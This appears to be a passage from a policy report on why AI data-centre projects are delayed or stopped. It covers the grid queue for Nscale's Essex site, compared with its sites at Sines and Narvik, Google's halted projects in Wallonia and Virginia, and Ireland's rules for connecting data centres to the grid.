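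If the answer is yes, or yes after upgrades, the developer gets an offer with a price and a date. Accepting it gives the project a place in the queue. To get a confirmed offer, the developer now also has to prove that it has rights to the land and is making progress with planning, a test known as Gate 2. The network companies have to plan for every accepted offer, even if nothing has been built yet, so they can turn away a new applicant from a substation with unused capacity because other projects have already reserved it.

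Reinforcing the network is often the slowest step. It can require larger transformers, new cables or a new substation, and some of this work needs separate planning consent. Many projects may depend on the same upgrade, so one delay can hold up all of them. The last step is energisation, when the network company tests the link and switches on the supply, sometimes in stages.

Loughton had a connection agreement and planning permission but no power. If the problem is London-wide, it lies in the shared network rather than the cable to Nscale's site, and Nscale cannot fix it by building faster.

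### The reform of the queue

Projects used to connect to the grid in the order they applied. Holding a place was cheap, so developers asked for power at sites they might never build, and some hoped to sell a site once it had a connection date. According to Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), accepted offers to large electricity users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. National peak demand on 11 February 2026 was 45 GW. Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026) counts 315 data-centre projects in the transmission queue, asking for about 73 GW.

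Not all of the proposed data centres are speculative. In a NESO survey, respondents for 71 data centres with about 20 GW of demand said that the backers had taken a final decision to invest. Even if most of the other projects were dropped, the remaining ones would need far more power than the 2.4 GW that British data centres have now.

The main reform replaced the old order with a rule of "first ready and needed, first connected". Power stations and batteries have to be ready to build and fit the government's clean-power plan for 2030, which pushed more than 300 GW of them down the list. Data centres and other electricity users only have to be ready. Ofgem accepts that this unintentionally led to "excessive growth" in the number of users waiting. In February 2026 it also said there was no mechanism for putting strategically important users first, so data centres had no formal priority.

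In March, the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) proposed reserving future grid capacity for projects of national importance and offering them capacity that other projects give up. Its examples included AI Growth Zones, vehicle-charging hubs and factories switching to electricity. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers and Ofgem rewrite connection agreements and change the order of the queue. Under this plan, priority would go only to the data centres that ministers choose. None of the five growth zones that existed in January 2026 covered Loughton, so ministers would have had to choose the data centre there separately.

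Other data centres would face harder conditions. In July Ofgem proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, payable when a developer accepts a grid connection offer. The developer would get the money back when the site received power, but lose it if the project left the queue early. For a 90 MW site like Loughton, the fee would be £21 million to £64 million. Developers would also have to keep proving that their projects were progressing. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) expects the tests to include securing a customer and ordering equipment with long delivery times. The rules would cover data centres that already have offers, so without Microsoft, Nscale could lose its place in the queue as well as its revenue.

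Ofgem is also working on faster ways to connect to the grid. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* describes a plan to let large users build their own high-voltage equipment when the network company is too slow. Data centres that agree to cut their load when the grid is under stress could also connect sooner. The technology looks promising. In British trials, National Grid has cut an AI site's demand by a third within seconds without disturbing critical calculations, according to Electric Insights. Some developers are trying to avoid the queue altogether by connecting their data centres to the gas network, and Ofgem knows of about 117 such enquiries and applications.

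Ofgem says the reforms have brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. But the government concedes that the benefits depend heavily on location, and the consultation on the fee and the new tests closed only a month before Microsoft left Loughton.

### Sines

The developer Start Campus is building a large data-centre campus in Sines, a Portuguese port south of Lisbon, next to a coal-fired power station that closed in 2021. The plant left behind high-capacity power lines, as well as seawater channels that the campus uses for cooling. Start Campus already had its first building there when Nscale and Microsoft made their deal, so Nscale did not have to find its own land and grid connection.

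The campus takes its electricity from the Portuguese grid. Start Campus markets the supply as fully renewable, which usually means that a company buys wind and solar power under contract, though other plants may also supply the site.

The Sines campus has a troubled permitting history, although The Next Web says energy prices and planning conditions are better on the continent than in Britain. In November 2023 Portuguese prosecutors carried out searches in a corruption investigation that covered the data centre as well as lithium and hydrogen projects. The prime minister, António Costa, resigned the same day and denied wrongdoing. Nscale benefited because someone else had started the permitting process years earlier.

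Microsoft's first order, which Sacra's *Nscale wins Microsoft sovereign AI deal* dates to October 2025, was for 12,600 Blackwell GPUs. Together they draw about 20 MW, according to Computer Weekly. By July 2026, according to The Next Web, Nscale had invested €695 million to supply Microsoft with 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs. At 3.2 kW each, these would need about 211 MW before cooling, more than four times the power of Loughton's first stage.

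The investment figures for the Portuguese and Essex sites are not comparable. Nscale's €695 million for Portugal is about €10,500 per GPU, which is too little to include the chips. The £2 billion for Loughton, in Essex, is about £87,000 per GPU in the first stage, so it probably does include them. The Portuguese site is much larger, despite its smaller investment figure.

The customer at Sines is Microsoft, not OpenAI, so the project is separate from Stargate UK. The Next Web nonetheless presents Sines as the place where the money went while Stargate UK stalled.

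It is harder to tell how much of Sines is running. In March 2026, five months after the first order, Computer Weekly still listed it among the data centres Nscale was building. In October Ingham reported that the two companies were still working together there, which suggests that the contract is still in force but doesn't show whether any chips are running.

### Narvik

Nscale announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 with OpenAI and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, and gave a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The site is at Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle. Computer Weekly lists plans for 230 MW, followed by another 290 MW. Aker supplied the land as part of a $285 million investment in Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

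Sacra's *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility* lists hydropower, a cool climate and low local demand for electricity as the Norwegian site's attractions. Unlike Britain, Norway also sets wholesale electricity prices by region, so a data centre in the north benefits from lower prices when hydropower there is plentiful.

Bloomberg described OpenAI as an anchor customer, but Microsoft soon became the larger customer. In September 2025, Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar agreement for capacity at Narvik, which Sacra puts at 52,000 GPUs. In April 2026, it signed another agreement for more than 30,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*.

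Reports that Microsoft has replaced OpenAI at Narvik are broadly consistent with the size of these orders. If the 52,000 GPUs are Blackwells, they need about 104 MW. The 30,000 Rubins need another 96 MW. Adding 15% for cooling and overheads brings the total to 230 MW, which is the entire first phase. OpenAI could still take space in the 290 MW extension, or use the site indirectly, because it rents a lot of computing from Microsoft. Neither the order sizes nor the announcements show that OpenAI had a binding contract and gave it up. Its plans may have been as loose as the ones it announced for Britain.

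The evidence on permits is indirect. In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed loans for Narvik from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's export credit agency. The same lenders could provide the same amount again for a further 115 MW, but have not committed to it. Lenders making loans this large normally check that a project has its land, its main permits and a source of power, and these lenders could also see a contract with Microsoft. The loans are therefore stronger evidence than anything the British government had for Loughton when it publicised the £1.9 billion contract.

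Nscale still described Narvik as under development in May, seven months before the target date for 100,000 GPUs. It has finished a smaller Norwegian site at Glomfjord, where Computer Weekly reports that 30 MW is operating in prefabricated units.

### Regulation, the grid or the developer

| | Loughton | Sines | Narvik |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announced with Nscale | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2025 |
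| GPUs for Microsoft | 23,040 | 12,600, then 66,000 | 52,000, then over 30,000 |
| Who provided the site | Nscale | Start Campus | Aker |
| Power | British grid, possibly gas fuel cells | Portuguese grid | Norwegian hydropower |
| Permits | Planning permission by July 2026 | Earlier campus permits, later under investigation | Indirect evidence from lenders |
| Time to operation | Over four years, on the current grid date | Over five months for the first order | Over ten months |
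| Position in late 2026 | No named customer | Microsoft still involved | Microsoft still involved |

Planning law explains little of the difference. Nscale got its British planning permission within about ten months of the announcement, and it would still be waiting for electricity if permission had come on the first day. Price wasn't the obstacle either, because British industrial power was already expensive when Microsoft agreed to come to Loughton. The grid connection date, however, changed after that agreement.

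American export rules do not explain it either. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have exempted Britain and Norway, but not Portugal, from its limits on chip numbers. If the rule had survived, Sines would have been harder to supply with chips than Loughton.

That leaves the grid, where physical limits and regulation both cause delays. Missing transformers are a physical limit, but the queue rules also let speculative projects reserve capacity and for years gave network companies misleading signals about where to build. Ofgem names both causes but does not say how much of the delay comes from each. If the new fee drives out other projects near London and Loughton's date hardly improves, the shortage is mostly one of equipment.

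Nscale's readiness also mattered. Partners provided the sites at Narvik and Sines, and Nscale is leasing the building in Barstow, Texas, where it plans 234 MW for Microsoft. Loughton was the only project where Nscale had to secure the land, permission and power itself, and it announced an opening date before it had all three. A more experienced developer could not have sped up the grid upgrade, but it might have chosen a different site or promised less.

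Nscale's small project with BT is going ahead in British buildings that already have power, under the same planning system and energy regulator as Loughton. This also suggests that whether a site has power matters more than which country it is in, although it does not show that Nscale could have found 50 MW elsewhere in Britain.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the sites differed. Loughton was a new site near a crowded capital, Sines was an existing campus beside an old power station, and Narvik was in a region with spare hydropower. A new site outside Lisbon or Oslo might also have waited years. Delays are common everywhere. Pratty cites an estimate by Sightline Climate, a research firm, that power constraints, equipment shortages or local opposition could hold up 30–50% of the data-centre capacity expected worldwide in 2026.

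It is also unclear why Microsoft left Essex. A customer that signed for Blackwell GPUs in 2025 would have little use for them in the 2030s, so the delay alone was reason enough to leave. But Microsoft had already ordered nearly 100,000 newer Rubin GPUs from Nscale in Norway and Portugal, so it may also have needed the British capacity less. Because both orders came before its exit, they do not show that it moved the Loughton order abroad.

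## Google in Belgium and Virginia: two sites halted in one week

Nscale's project in Essex lost its date for receiving power and its customer before it became a data centre. Google had got further, with official approval and construction under way at both Farciennes in Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south of Belgium, and Botetourt County, Virginia. *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week* (Lutz, 2026) describes how both projects stopped. On 23 November 2026 a Virginia judge voided the county's agreement with Google, and three days later Walloon inspectors ordered about 300 construction workers at Farciennes to stop work.

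### Farciennes

Google bought 53 hectares in a business park at Farciennes, near Charleroi, in 2019. In July 2023 it applied to build three data centres there, and the region agreed in February 2024, under strict environmental conditions. The Brussels Times' *Google's seventh data centre in Belgium approved under strict environmental conditions* explains that the project's carbon footprint was the reason for them. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google breaks ground on second Belgian data center campus worth 1bn*, the three buildings would cover about 53,000 square metres, and the grid operator Elia had confirmed that 200–300 MW of power would be available.

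The 2024 permit was for air-cooled buildings. In 2025 Google decided to merge two of them into one larger building cooled with water from the river Sambre. Stan (2026) reports in *Greenpeace*, an article for The Next Web, that the Walloon administration approved the new design in April 2026. Residents appealed to the regional government, and in August the planning minister, François Desquesnes, overturned the approval.

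Water cooling usually needs less electricity than air cooling because evaporation carries the heat away, but the evaporated water does not return to the river. Google asked for 600 cubic metres an hour and would have returned less than a quarter of it. 4Nieuws' *Google datacenter Farciennes* (2026) calculates that the river would have lost at least 450 cubic metres an hour, or 10,800 a day if the plant ran day and night. The average would be lower because cooling takes less water in winter, but it takes the most in hot weather, when rivers tend to be low.

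The region's waterways administration had advised in favour of the plan. Desquesnes refused it as a precaution, arguing that climate change made it impossible to guarantee the water supply in future years. His reason was relevant because the plan depended on the river, but it was a judgement about future droughts, and another minister could have accepted the administration's advice.

Google appealed to the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, and work on the site continued. On 25 November, Greenpeace Belgium announced an urgent procedure to stop it, with satellite images as evidence (*Google poursuit ses travaux sans permis à Farciennes*, 2026). Desquesnes announced an investigation the same day, and inspectors arrived the next day. They verbally ordered Google to stop work, according to Telecompaper's *Google ordered to halt data centre construction in Wallonia*. *Google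 a dû suspendre le chantier d'un data center en Belgique* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the inspectors found an almost finished three-hectare building with no valid permit, and that the region would send a report to the public prosecutor.

Google disagrees about the permit. According to its account in The Brussels Times' *Google insists Belgian data centre works had been approved* (2026), it began work on the new design under the April permit. After August, it says, it mainly kept the site safe and maintained, and any other work was allowed by the 2024 permit. The minister's decision did not cancel the 2024 permit, and Google says nobody is challenging it.

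Greenpeace has drone footage of roof work done in the two months before the halt. The work goes beyond maintenance, but it could still be lawful if the building matches the 2024 plan. Desquesnes said after the halt that he was still investigating exactly what Google was building.

The building is three hectares, or 30,000 square metres. The three original buildings would have averaged just under 18,000 square metres each, and two of them merged would come to about 35,000. The building is therefore closer in size to the merged design than to one of the original three. This is weak evidence for the merged design, because the original buildings may have differed in size and the two figures may not measure area in the same way.

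The Council of State will hear Google's appeal on 7 January 2027. It will decide whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the Sambre has enough water. If Google wins, the minister would normally have to decide the residents' appeal again, and could rule against Google again with better reasons. Google could instead return to the air-cooled plan or apply for a new permit that covers what it has already built. The prosecutor's file adds another risk, because Walloon planning law allows a court to order the owner of an unlawful building to alter or demolish it. Google said it stopped "pending additional guidance" (Kitson, 2026, *Google halts construction of Belgian data centre on authorities' order*), so it has not given up the site.

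Wallonia then refused Google a permit for another data centre on 8 December. Euronews' *Belgium blocks second Google data centre in under two weeks* (2026) reports that the region refused because Google had more than doubled the site's planned energy use midway through the application. Boursorama's *Nouveau revers en Belgique pour Google* (2026) describes the decision as the refusal of a building permit, so it should cost Google far less than the halt at Farciennes. The Citizen's *Belgian stops Google data centre construction amid planning dispute* (2026) mentions a similar step against Google by the Finnish authorities.

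### Botetourt County

The Virginia case concerned how Botetourt County's board of supervisors, its elected governing body, held a meeting on 24 June 2025. All Virginia News' *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote* (2026) draws on the county's records of that day. The supervisors spent more than an hour in closed session, where they discussed land at the county's Greenfield site and companies that had not yet announced their interest. When they returned to the public meeting, they immediately took up a performance agreement with Google that was not on the published agenda, and passed it 5–0 without discussion.

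A performance agreement is a contract in which a company typically promises investment and a county offers land, tax relief or other help in return. Virginia's Freedom of Information Act, which covers meetings as well as documents, allows a board to discuss such deals in private. But a decision made in private takes effect only if the board then votes on it in public, after making its substance reasonably clear.

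Robert Dallas, a landowner, sued over this in early November 2026. He lives half a mile from the 312-acre site (Graham, 2026, *Botetourt County suit challenges local government on data center vote*). He claims that the supervisors discussed the agreement in closed session and then approved it without discussing its substance (Adams, 2026, *Botetourt County landowner sues county over how it made its deal*). He sued the board, the county's economic development authority and Google's property developer (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*).

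Judge Michael Doucette ruled for Dallas about three weeks later. He found that "circumstantial evidence convincingly proved" that the supervisors had agreed to the resolution in the closed meeting. He rejected the county's defence that its violations were technical, voided the approval, stopped construction and told the county to hold a proper public hearing. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Transparency News, 11/24/26* (2026) values the campus at $3 billion. Megan Rhyne, the coalition's director, said that judges in Virginia rarely invalidate a decision over a breach of this law.

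Reports differ on how much the judge voided. All Virginia News reports that the ruling voided only the board's actions on 24 June concerning Google, but Lutz reports that it also voided the county's actions since then. If Lutz is right, the county may have to repeat several later decisions.

In Virginia, the supervisors can hold the hearing and approve the same agreement, so Google does not have to redesign anything. The defendants can also appeal. But seventeen months have passed since the first vote, and the supervisors would now have to defend the deal to people who have read about the lawsuit.

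A procedural fault also stopped another data centre project in Virginia. Prince William County rezoned land beside the Manassas battlefield for data centres in December 2023, but a judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not advertised the hearings properly. The developer QTS dropped its appeal to the state's Supreme Court in July 2026, ending plans for a 2,100-acre complex, according to Soisson (2026) in *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*. Correcting the fault would have meant asking the county to vote again on a project that had become very unpopular.

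### Why a late reversal costs more than a refusal

In all three disputes, an authority granted an approval and someone later had it undone. A builder refused at the start loses what it spent on plans and perhaps an option on the land. Prince William County's supervisors refused another developer at that stage on 7 July 2026, when they voted against an amendment needed for a large data centre, and the developer was free to start looking for another site the next day (Williams (2026), *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*).

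After a reversal, the builder has also paid for things it cannot move. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost, and most of it could be used elsewhere. The rest is mainly the land, the building and the power and cooling systems, most of which stay where they are. If the $3 billion for Botetourt includes the chips, about $600 million would be tied to the site once the campus was finished. Google had spent only part of that when the judge stopped work.

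Builders could avoid this by waiting until nobody can appeal any more, but waiting is also expensive. Waiting from April to August for the residents' appeal would have cost about $180 million, at the $543 million a year that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a 100 MW American site. A company that expects its permit to survive has good reason to start at once, as Google did in April. Continuing after August was a different risk, because by then Google knew that the minister had refused the new design.

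A half-built site also weakens the builder's bargaining position, since it can no longer credibly threaten to leave. The region's position is weaker too, because an empty three-hectare building would be awkward for it as well as for Google. Farciennes is among the poorest municipalities in Wallonia, and in 2024 officials expected about 400 direct jobs from the project.

Even an early refusal can cost a developer a lot of money. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) quotes Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, who thinks communities have a good chance of stopping even a $10 billion project because operators spend so much before they get permission. If she is right, developers are best off learning about local opposition before they apply. Officials in Seoul have tried to make developers do this. In July, after months of protest by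 residents who wanted the city's Geumcheon district to revoke a building permit, they announced that new sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

### Who may object, and when

*Accès à la justice au niveau des États membres*, the EU's legal guide on its Portail e-Justice européen, describes Belgium as a "somewhat complex" federal state. Its regions decide on planning and most environmental permits. In Wallonia, a large project usually needs a single permit that covers both the building and its effects on the surroundings. The region consults the public before granting the permit, and anyone with an interest in the matter then has 20 days to appeal to the regional government.

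That appeal reopens the whole decision. The minister can reach the opposite conclusion from the administration on the same facts, as Desquesnes did over the river. Whoever loses can go to the Council of State within 60 days, but only on points of law.

EU law makes it harder for a member state to exclude people from these disputes. The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires an assessment before a project likely to have significant environmental effects gets permission. Residents with a sufficient interest can challenge the permission in court. Environmental organisations that meet national criteria automatically count as having an interest, so a group such as Greenpeace does not need to own land nearby. The Water Framework Directive generally forbids states from authorising a project that would worsen a river's condition. Desquesnes's concern about the Sambre is closely related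 to that rule, although he based his refusal on uncertainty about future supply.

Belgian courts can take years to decide a case. In August 2022 an opponent asked the Council of State to annul a permit for ten wind turbines in Hainaut, the province that includes Farciennes. The court was still issuing judgments in the case nearly four years later (Conseil d'État, 2026). Google's hearing is due much sooner, but the final judgment may still take some time.

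In Virginia, elected supervisors make the main zoning decisions. The state does not require a general environmental assessment for private projects, and federal law requires one only if the project needs federal money, land or permits. Residents therefore argue about water, noise and power at the county's hearing. If they lose, they have 30 days to challenge the decision in court. They generally have to own or occupy property nearby and show that the decision harms them in particular. Judges defer to the supervisors on the merits as long as reasonable people could disagree about the decision.

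This pushes American opponents towards procedural arguments, which judges take more seriously. The open-meetings law was especially useful to Dallas because anyone denied their rights under it can sue, and the 30-day limit for zoning cases does not apply. Dallas was therefore able to sue more than sixteen months after the vote. The law also gives these cases priority over most others, which helps explain the quick ruling.

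The two systems expose a builder to different risks. In Wallonia, opponents can get a second decision on the project itself if they ask within weeks. In Virginia, they may find a procedural mistake much later, when the builder has spent more, but the county can often correct it and approve the same project again. Google could have reduced the Virginia risk by insisting that the county put the agreement on its agenda and explain it in public. It could do less about the Belgian risk, other than keep the air-cooled design that the region had already approved.

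### Faster permits in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Each member state would have to designate "acceleration zones" where authorities decide on permits within 12 months. Ireland, which chairs the negotiations between member states, circulated a compromise text on 16 November. Lutz reports that this version drops a duty to assess effects on rivers and other water bodies inside the zones, on the grounds that national permitting already covers them. Telecoms ministers were due to discuss the bill on 1 December.

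The Act probably would not have saved the river-cooled design at Farciennes, even if it had been in force. The proposed time limit would not have helped, because Wallonia approved the original application in about seven months, well within that limit, and the minister decided the residents' appeal about four months after the amended permit. The compromise text would not have removed the water objection either, because it leaves water to national permitting, and Desquesnes was applying Walloon rules. A measure that protected permits from later appeals would have made a difference, but it would have to be compatible with the rights that EU environmental law gives residents.

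A strict deadline could work against developers that change their plans. If an authority learns with only a few months left that a site will use twice as much energy as planned, it may find it safer to refuse than to restart the assessment. On 8 December, Wallonia refused a project that had changed in this way, although no EU deadline applied.

Some European governments are also moving in the opposite direction from the Commission. The News International reports that Denmark has approved legislation that could put data centres at the back of the queue for electricity, and that Scotland, which is outside the EU, has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites (the very large data centres that cloud companies use).

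In the United States, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 telling federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The order helps projects that need a federal permit but does not change a county's duties to its residents. A second order, in December 2025, told agencies to challenge state laws on AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace those laws with a single national standard, which Congress has not passed. Lutz notes that both the December order and the March request left decisions about where data centres go to states and localities.

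A faster federal review or a national standard for AI models would not have changed the result in Botetourt, because the supervisors' vote broke a state law about meetings. The county could have avoided the case with little effort by announcing the agreement and discussing it before the vote.

### Counting blocked projects

STL Partners, a research and consulting firm, estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of data-centre investment in Europe and $77 billion in the United States. Data Center Watch, a project of the American security firm 10a Labs, has published much larger totals for the United States. The European Data Center Monitor counted more than 70 projects that opponents or authorities had blocked or cut back between January and April 2026, which The News International suggests is about as many as in the whole of 2025.

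| Count | Area | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL Partners | Europe | No dates reported | Delays and cancellations | $42 billion |
| STL Partners | United States | No dates reported | Delays and cancellations | $77 billion |
| European Data Center Monitor | Europe | January–April 2026 | Projects blocked or cut back | Over 70 projects |
| Data Center Watch | United States | Up to March 2025 | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | $64 billion |
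| Data Center Watch | United States | Second quarter of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $98 billion |

Data Center Watch's figure for a single quarter is higher than STL Partners' figure for the whole American backlash, partly because the dollar totals depend on announced values, which are unreliable. The Farciennes project was reported at €600 million when it was approved in February 2024 and at €1 billion a few months later. Announced values also differ in whether they include chips and later phases, so one very large project can change a total by billions. A $10 billion project would be nearly a quarter of the European figure.

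Data Center Watch classed $46 billion of its first $64 billion total as delayed, and a delayed project can still go ahead. Botetourt would add $3 billion to such a count today, even if the supervisors approve the agreement again in a few months. QTS's complex at Manassas will not be built, but a total that combines delayed and blocked projects counts both the same way. A project that stays in difficulty for a year could also appear in more than one period, so adding Data Center Watch's two figures together could count it twice.

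The groups must also decide what caused each delay. A count of public opposition should leave out projects held up mainly by the grid, such as Nscale's site in Essex, even if local people also objected. No count can include projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

STL Partners' figures, the only ones here that cover both sides of the Atlantic, suggest that a European project is more likely to be disrupted by opposition than an American one. Opposition has disrupted almost twice as much investment in the United States, but the United States also builds far more and has roughly fifteen times as much AI compute as the European Union. If opposition were equally strong in both places, the American total should be many times the European one.

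That comparison is rough because the dollar figures cover all kinds of data centres, "Europe" may include Britain and Norway, and existing compute is a poor guide to how much companies are now trying to build. It would be better to compare the power capacity developers applied for in each place with the capacity authorities refused, delayed or later revoked. Until someone publishes those figures, the totals show that opposition is costly on both continents, but they only weakly support the idea that Europe is the harder place to build.

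## Ireland: a grid regulator closes and reopens the door

In Ireland, a general rule about electricity connections stopped most new data centres around Dublin for four years, although no minister had ordered this. Google's opponents in Belgium and Virginia, by contrast, had to challenge a particular permit or vote. The Irish energy regulator replaced the rule in December 2025, and a new data centre can now join the grid if its owner also provides enough generation or storage to match its demand.

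### Data centres' share of Irish electricity

Ireland's Central Statistics Office, or CSO, publishes the electricity use of data centres in gigawatt-hours (GWh).

| Year | Data centres | Share of all metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 GWh | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 GWh | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 GWh | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 GWh | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 GWh | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 GWh | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 14% |
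| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 23% |

Data centres' electricity use in 2025 equals a constant load of about 875 MW, more than all the homes in Irish towns and cities used. Data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use since 2015. Use by all other customers rose by only 8% in those ten years.

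The figures cover all data centres, including those that run ordinary cloud services. They are slightly approximate because electricity suppliers do not record data centres as a separate category. The CSO identifies them by searching for operators' names and checking the heaviest users.

Nearly all of this load is in Dublin, which has 97% of the country's data centres, according to the law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026).

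### How the 2021 direction became a stop

EirGrid runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, and the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) regulates it. The CRU is independent and answers to a parliamentary committee rather than to the minister, according to an official account published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024).

In June 2021 the CRU opened a consultation on data centres, which it saw as a growing threat to the security of the electricity supply, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The options were to leave the rules alone, impose a moratorium or set stricter conditions for connection. The CRU chose stricter conditions, and on 23 November 2021 it directed the grid companies to apply them.

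Grid operators had to consider whether a site was in a "constrained" part of the grid, one with little spare capacity. They also had to consider whether the applicant could provide its own dispatchable generation (plant that can be switched on when needed) and cut its demand on request. Capacity Media reported that the criteria applied to all unsigned connection contracts; developers who had already signed kept their contracts.

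The CRU said that a moratorium would not be appropriate. But another law firm, William Fry, explains that the direction allowed a connection offer only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system, which resulted in a moratorium in practice. EirGrid judged those needs. It treated the whole Dublin region as constrained and did not expect to connect more data centres there until about 2028, so even a good project at a well-chosen substation could fail to get a connection offer. When the CRU changed the policy in 2025, it told the grid companies to look at each application and its exact location instead of the "current broader regional approach".

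Despite the stop, data centres' electricity use rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025 as companies filled the capacity they had already contracted. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025, but it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the stop caused, because a data centre can take years to reach its full load. EirGrid expects data centres to account for 31% of national electricity demand by 2034 on existing contracts alone. That forecast may be somewhat high, since it assumed data centres would use 9.4 TWh in 2025 and actual metered use was 7.7 TWh.

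The stop therefore favoured companies that were already in Dublin. A new competitor could get a signed connection there only by buying or renting from a company that held one.

### Google at Grange Castle

Google already had two data centres at Grange Castle, a business park in west Dublin, when it applied to build a third, of about 72,400 square metres. South Dublin County Council refused permission in August 2024, mainly because the electricity network did not have enough capacity and the site would have no significant renewable generation of its own. The council also objected that Google had no fixed agreement for a grid connection and had not said clearly what renewable power it would buy in Ireland.

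The CRU addressed its direction to the grid companies, not councils. But once those companies were refusing connections, a council had reason to question approving a building that might never have power. In Essex, planners approved Nscale's site, and the network company then moved the connection date to the 2030s. Google received its refusal before it started building, and it kept its existing data centres and their connections.

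The council's point about the grid is consistent with EirGrid's position since 2021. The council's demand for renewable power on the site is harder to defend. Solar panels covering a roof of 72,400 square metres would produce less than 2 MW on average in the Irish climate, and a large data centre needs tens of megawatts. Hardly any large data centre near a city could meet that demand in full.

### The December 2025 policy

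The CRU published its new connection policy on 12 December 2025. It covers only data centres that apply for new or additional capacity from that date. Earlier applications stay under the old rules. A site's obligations depend on its maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The CRU states this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts for a data centre.

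| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None required | None required |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | A plant on the site, behind the site's own meter, that can cover its full capacity | 80% of yearly demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Dispatchable generation or storage, on the site or nearby, that matches its full capacity | 80% of yearly demand |

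For the largest sites, the plant must have its own grid connection and meter and sell its electricity in the wholesale market. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that "nearby" means electrically close, ideally at the same connection point, because a power station a few kilometres away is little help if the line between it and the data centre has no spare capacity. The developer can build the plant or pay another company to provide it, and several data centres may be able to share one.

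The renewable electricity can come from anywhere in the Republic, so a Dublin site could buy from a wind farm in Kerry. It must be additional, which rules out wind and solar farms that have been supported by the state's subsidy schemes. The developer must present a credible plan when it applies, and then has six years from the day the site first receives power to reach 80%. Matheson notes that the CRU left this requirement out of its February 2025 draft and that its return was unexpected.

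Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a connection. The grid companies must also consider whether the location is constrained, and if they are not satisfied, they reject the application. They must give objective reasons for a refusal, and EU law limits the grounds they can use. They must also regularly publish where the network has spare capacity, which would let developers check before buying land.

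The CRU wants the state to decide where data centres should go and to plan the grid around them, rather than rely on connection rules in the long term. In January 2026 the government published a plan to place very large electricity users beside renewable generation, mostly from 2030. Until those sites exist, the connection policy largely determines where a data centre can be built.

### What a 100 MW applicant would have to build

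A 100 MW site, which could power and cool roughly 40,000 Blackwell GPUs, is in the top band. At constant full load it would use 876 GWh a year, equal to 2.7% of all the electricity metered in Ireland in 2025.

The developer first needs 100 MW of dispatchable capacity after "de-rating", which means counting a plant at less than its maximum output because it may be out of service, or a battery may be empty, when the grid is short of power. The percentages come from the latest auction in Ireland's capacity market, which pays plants to be available. If a gas plant were counted at 90% and a battery at 40%, the developer would need a 111 MW gas plant or a 250 MW battery. The plant must be free to run whenever the system needs it, apart from routine maintenance, so emergency diesel generators with a legal limit on running hours would not qualify. Any backup supply for the data centre itself is in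 addition to the 100 MW.

The site also needs 701 GWh a year of new renewable electricity. That would take about 285 MW of Irish wind turbines if they produce 28% of their maximum output on average, or about 730 MW of solar panels at 11%. A site that ran at 70% of full load would need 30% less of either. The renewable plant can count towards the 100 MW of dispatchable capacity, but only at its de-rated value. This is low for wind and solar because they may produce little on a calm winter evening.

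The data centre cannot operate, or increase to its full 100 MW, until the matching plant is ready. If the site first receives power in 2030, it has until 2036 to meet its renewable requirement. A developer that misses either requirement can have its import capacity reduced, or lose its guaranteed supply so that the grid companies can cut it off when power is short. A site that provides its required generation is exempt from the mandatory cuts that other large users can face in an emergency.

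### The companies' objection

Developers used to treat electricity as a running cost, which they paid once tenants were paying rent. *Power Before Revenue* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an investor newsletter, warns that a company that still plans this way will raise the money for a building and then find that it has to finance a power plant too. The CRU points out that the plant can earn money by selling electricity, but the policy limits how much. According to Matheson, a data centre's plant can bid only for one-year contracts in the capacity market, while other new plants normally get ten-year contracts, which lenders generally prefer.

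An AI data centre can probably afford this. At €2 million per megawatt, a high figure for a gas plant, 111 MW would cost about €220 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American site more than twice as much. The wind or solar power need not add to the capital cost, because the developer can sign a long contract to buy it. A company renting space to ordinary businesses has more reason to complain, because the equipment in its building is worth far less.

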